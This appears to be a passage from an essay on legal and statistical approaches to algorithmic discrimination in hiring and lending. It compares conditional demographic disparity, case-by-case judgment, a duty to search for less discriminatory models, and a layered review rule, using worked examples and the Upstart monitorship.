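In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that no one can turn EU discrimination law into code, because the law deliberately leaves its main questions open. Judges decide in each case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and which statistics are relevant. How large a gap matters may depend on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and the country's history of injustice. A developer who programs in a metric and a threshold takes these decisions away from judges, and can choose the metric and threshold that suit the product.

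They would still give every judge the same starting point, a statistic called conditional demographic disparity (CDD). It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones, among people who are alike on some relevant factor, such as the job they applied for. If $Z$ is that factor, the disparity for group $g$ among applicants with $Z=i$ is

$$DD_i = P(A=g \mid \hat{Y}=0, Z=i) - P(A=g \mid \hat{Y}=1, Z=i).$$

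A positive result means that the group makes up more of the rejected applicants than of the selected ones. Amazon, which added the measure to its bias-checking software, averages the results, giving each category a weight equal to its number of applicants, $n_i$:

$$CDD = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i n_i \, DD_i.$$

Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a warehouse job, and the tool selects half of each sex. Another 20 men and 80 women apply for an office job, and the tool selects a quarter of each sex. Overall, it selects 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Women make up 56 per cent of the rejected applicants and 40 per cent of the selected ones, a disparity of 0.16. Within each job the disparity is zero, so the conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is also zero. A judge could conclude that the gap comes from the jobs people applied for, but might still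 ask whether the employer had steered women towards the office job.

The choice of factor can hide discrimination as well as explain it. If a tool prefers applicants with unbroken work histories, and an auditor compares only people with similar histories, the CDD for women may be zero even though a court should be examining that preference. Averaging can also hide gaps. In the example where only a three-way breakdown reveals them, an auditor who calculated the CDD for women within each combination of race and age would get an average of zero, because women do worse than men in two of the four combinations and better by the same amount in the other two.

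Conditioning on a well-chosen factor can reveal a gap that the overall figures miss. In the example where correcting for age seemed to create a sex gap, the overall disparity for women rises from 0.006 to 0.099 after the correction. Within age bands, the CDD is 0.087 before the correction and 0.083 after it, so it detects the bias against women both times.

### Judgment case by case

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give statistics a smaller role. They warn that developers who ask what value a fairness metric must have will usually get some form of "it depends" as an answer.

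A decision tree for EU law might contain four questions: did the employer act on grounds of a protected attribute, does EU law cover the situation, did a group suffer a particular disadvantage, and can the employer justify it? Courts ask much the same questions, but answering them takes interpretation that a metric can't provide. A refusal to hire pregnant applicants affects few women at any one time, yet the Court of Justice treats it as direct discrimination because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. A minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits excludes most women, but in *Kalliri* (2017) the Court assessed such a rule under the more lenient test for indirect discrimination, which lets a state try to justify it.

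Legal tests also change over time. In 1986 the European Court of Justice considered the case of Bilka, a company that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. EU law at the time guaranteed equal pay for men and women but did not mention neutral rules that happened to disadvantage one sex. The scheme would probably have passed a compliance checklist written a year earlier, but the Court held that the guarantee could cover such a rule if it affected far more women than men and the company had no objective justification.

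Weerts and colleagues add that a claimant in Europe does not always need statistics to raise a suspicion of indirect discrimination. This helps people in small groups, for whom reliable figures may not exist.

This approach works only if somebody suspects discrimination and sues. Wachter and colleagues observe that people may never learn that software put them at a disadvantage, since they can't see how it treated anyone else. Courts have also used conflicting statistical tests, so protection varies across Europe. And judges can miss what a simple count would reveal, such as the complete exclusion of older gay members in *Parris*.

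### A duty to search for a fairer model

An American plaintiff can already win a case by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but finding one is difficult from outside the company. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward methods require the trained model or a large part of its training data. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore propose requiring the company to search. To prove that its model was necessary, an employer would have to show that it had made a reasonable effort to find a fairer model before using its own.

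There is some precedent for making employers rule out less discriminatory alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer must show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose with less racial impact. The Supreme Court later described alternatives as something for the worker to prove, and Congress wrote that into law in 1991. But Black, Koepke and colleagues found that some courts have continued to consider alternatives when deciding whether an employer has proved necessity.

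The proposal relies on model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict equally well. Two models might each be right about 80 of 100 applicants but wrong about different people, so one may select far fewer women than the other. A developer therefore trains many candidates with different input features, settings, samples of the data or random seeds. The developer discards those that predict too poorly, measures the gaps of the rest on data held back from training, and picks the model with the smallest gap. The developer then uses a further set of data to check whether the improvement was real. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search across different types of model, using mortgage lending as its example.

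*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tested a simple search that chose the best of up to 100 models retrained at random. On US income data, the search narrowed the selection-rate gap of a decision tree by 4.5 percentage points without a significant loss of performance. For a random forest, which combines many trees, retraining on new samples narrowed the gap by only 1 point but slightly improved performance. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points and performance got worse. On a small German credit data set that had little disparity to begin with, the search did not significantly reduce the gap.

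Laufer and colleagues proved that different base rates make a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates unavoidable only for very accurate models, although employers sometimes raise it as a general objection. Suppose half of 500 younger applicants and 30 per cent of 500 older applicants are qualified, and a model's score is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect model scores 1. If it also selected 100 unqualified older applicants, it would select half of each age group and score 0.83. Any model that scores 0.83 or less therefore has an alternative that scores at least as well and has no age gap. A tool that selects 75 per cent of the qualified applicants and 25 per cent of the unqualified ones scores 0.50, so it has such an alternative.

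The theorem shows that an alternative exists, but a developer may not be able to build it from the available data. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem efficiently. With full information about the applicants, however, a developer could efficiently find a model that comes very close.

### When may the search stop?

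A search that could always continue would be an impossible duty. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developed a stopping rule for developers who retrain a model by the same random procedure each time. If $U_t$ is the smallest gap found among the first $t$ models, then with 95 per cent confidence the expected improvement from training one more is at most

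$$U_t \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{0.05} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right].$$

If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the limit on improvement is about 0.7 points after 101 models and 0.1 points after 1,001. A developer can stop training models when the possible improvement is no longer worth the cost of another one, and can show the calculation to a court.

In the experiments, the actual gains shrank faster than the formula guarantees. After about 60 models, each additional model added only hundredths of a percentage point. The gaps of the best and worst models often differed by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense would not have justified training fewer. But the researchers trained each model on at most 3,000 records, and they expect less variation and higher costs with the much larger data sets that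 lenders use. They also compared only white people with everyone else, so the results offer little evidence about combinations of attributes.

In practice, lenders' searches for fairer models are often much weaker. Most lenders interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a method that several engineers considered outdated. A few trained thousands of models and accepted a 1 or 2 per cent loss in performance, while others accepted no loss. Some lenders mainly wanted documents that would satisfy an examiner, so a legal duty to search could produce paperwork without making models fairer.

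The case of the online lender Upstart shows that a good-faith search for a less discriminatory model can end in disagreement. Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model, which approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. The monitors tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and accepted an alternative if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the performance of Upstart's own model. In September 2022 they reported an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had already changed its model. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* explains that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but objected that the monitors' alternative would reduce its models' accuracy by an unacceptable amount. Upstart offered its own alternative, which the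 monitors did not validate. The two sides were still deadlocked when the monitoring ended in 2024.

The monitors had the stronger argument. If a lender can't tell which of two models will perform better next year, a tiny difference on last year's data is a poor reason to keep the one with the larger disparity. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) leaves open whether the law should require, for example, a two-point reduction in disparity for each point of accuracy lost. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work, because a plaintiff could nearly always construct a model that looks better on existing data and fails on new applicants. They propose that courts ask whether a company could reasonably expect the alternative to be as accurate and significantly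 less discriminatory.

### When a model helps one group and harms another

Laufer and colleagues define "less discriminatory" for two groups, as a smaller gap between them. Lenders have to consider many more groups. One engineer described a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups to Black, Bogen and colleagues, who call the difficulty of narrowing every gap at once "train-crash".

In the sex and age example, the correction narrowed the age gap but widened the sex gap. Is the corrected tool less discriminatory?

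The corrected tool is less discriminatory if the largest gap is what counts, because the lower of the two ratios rises from 0.56 to 0.75. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) use this measure in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, minimising the largest gap between groups within strict limits on performance. The corrected tool does not qualify if every gap has to stay the same or shrink, because the sex gap widens. A woman suing over that gap would be right, as far as her own claim goes, to call the tool more discriminatory.

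American courts deal with one claim at a time and have no formula for weighing women's losses against older applicants' gains. An employer would be safest with a model that widens no gap between groups, since widening one may give someone else a claim. This rule would block some worthwhile improvements, but it would at least make the developer keep looking for a model that meets it. In the example, equal selection rates in all four subgroups would satisfy everyone if the model still predicted performance just as well.

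### One report, several legal tests

A layered rule would use the same numbers for every attribute but would not attach the same legal consequence to them. None of the five jurisdictions has adopted such a rule in full, but lenders and their monitors already use parts of it. Relman Colfax wrote that the gap at Upstart "does not, standing alone, demonstrate a fair lending violation", but that it obliged the company to investigate alternatives. Many lenders also rate each model's risk and most thoroughly test those that affect customers most.

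For hiring software, the rule could work in three stages:

1. The maker or employer reports, for each job, the number of applicants, selection rate, impact ratio and margin of error for every group and combination, along with the number of people whose attributes are unknown.
2. A low ratio triggers a closer review. For a small subgroup, the reviewer first checks whether chance could explain the gap, and collects more data if the answer is unclear.
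3. If the gap appears real, the employer has to meet the legal test for the attribute concerned, which in the United States is weaker for age than for sex and race.

Because a high ratio would not protect the employer from a lawsuit and a low one would not prove that it had broken the law, the employer would have less reason to manipulate the figures or hire to a quota than under a fixed threshold. In the three-way example, chance would almost never produce such large gaps with 100 applicants in each subgroup, so the reviewer would go on to compare older Black women with older Black men.

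*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) reports a common criticism of laws that have a separate set of exceptions for each ground: they assume that discrimination rests on a single ground, so it may be hard to know which exceptions apply when grounds overlap. If a gap affects older women, for example, the employer would prefer the weaker test for age, while the women would prefer the stricter test for sex.

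Germany's rule that a justification must cover every ground is a good answer if sex played a part. But suppose a tool selects older applicants at 0.70 times the rate for younger ones and treats men and women identically. Older women and older men would both have a low ratio compared with younger men, so applying the sex test to the women alone would make no sense. The reviewer therefore has to compare older women with older men before choosing a test, as the court did in *Frappied*. If the same feature of the model produces both an age gap and a sex gap, the stricter test will usually decide whether the feature can be kept.

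A layered rule also depends on people to carry out the reviews. Lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues that they tested mainly because examiners visited regularly, and much less because customers might sue. The lenders concentrated on race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although lending law also covers age. The CFPB has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, so examiners' priorities can disappear with a change of government. A fixed threshold set by statute would be harder to abandon quietly.

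The table applies a uniform threshold of 0.8 and the four proposals to the two examples. The threshold is assumed to cover every combination, because the three-way example would otherwise pass with ratios of 1.00.

| Approach | Three-way example | Sex and age example | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform 0.8 threshold | Fails four subgroups, including older Black women, at 0.50 | Fails the tool before the correction (age, 0.56) and after it (sex, 0.75) | Nothing, once someone has defined the groups |
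| Conditional demographic disparity | 0 for sex, race and age; 0.06 for older Black women, if an auditor checks them as a group | Within age bands, 0.087 for women before the correction and 0.083 after | Which groups and factors to use, how large a gap matters, whether it is justified |
| Case-by-case judgment | Nothing until someone from a disadvantaged subgroup sues | Nothing until an older applicant or a woman sues | The comparison, the evidence and the justification |
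| Duty to search | Any equally good model with smaller gaps, if the search covers three-way combinations | A model that selects 32 per cent of every subgroup, if it predicts as well | When to stop, how much accuracy to give up, whose gap counts |
| Layered rule | Four subgroups at 0.50, for closer review | Age before the correction, sex after it, and women within each age band both times | Whether a small subgroup's gap is real, and which legal test applies to it |
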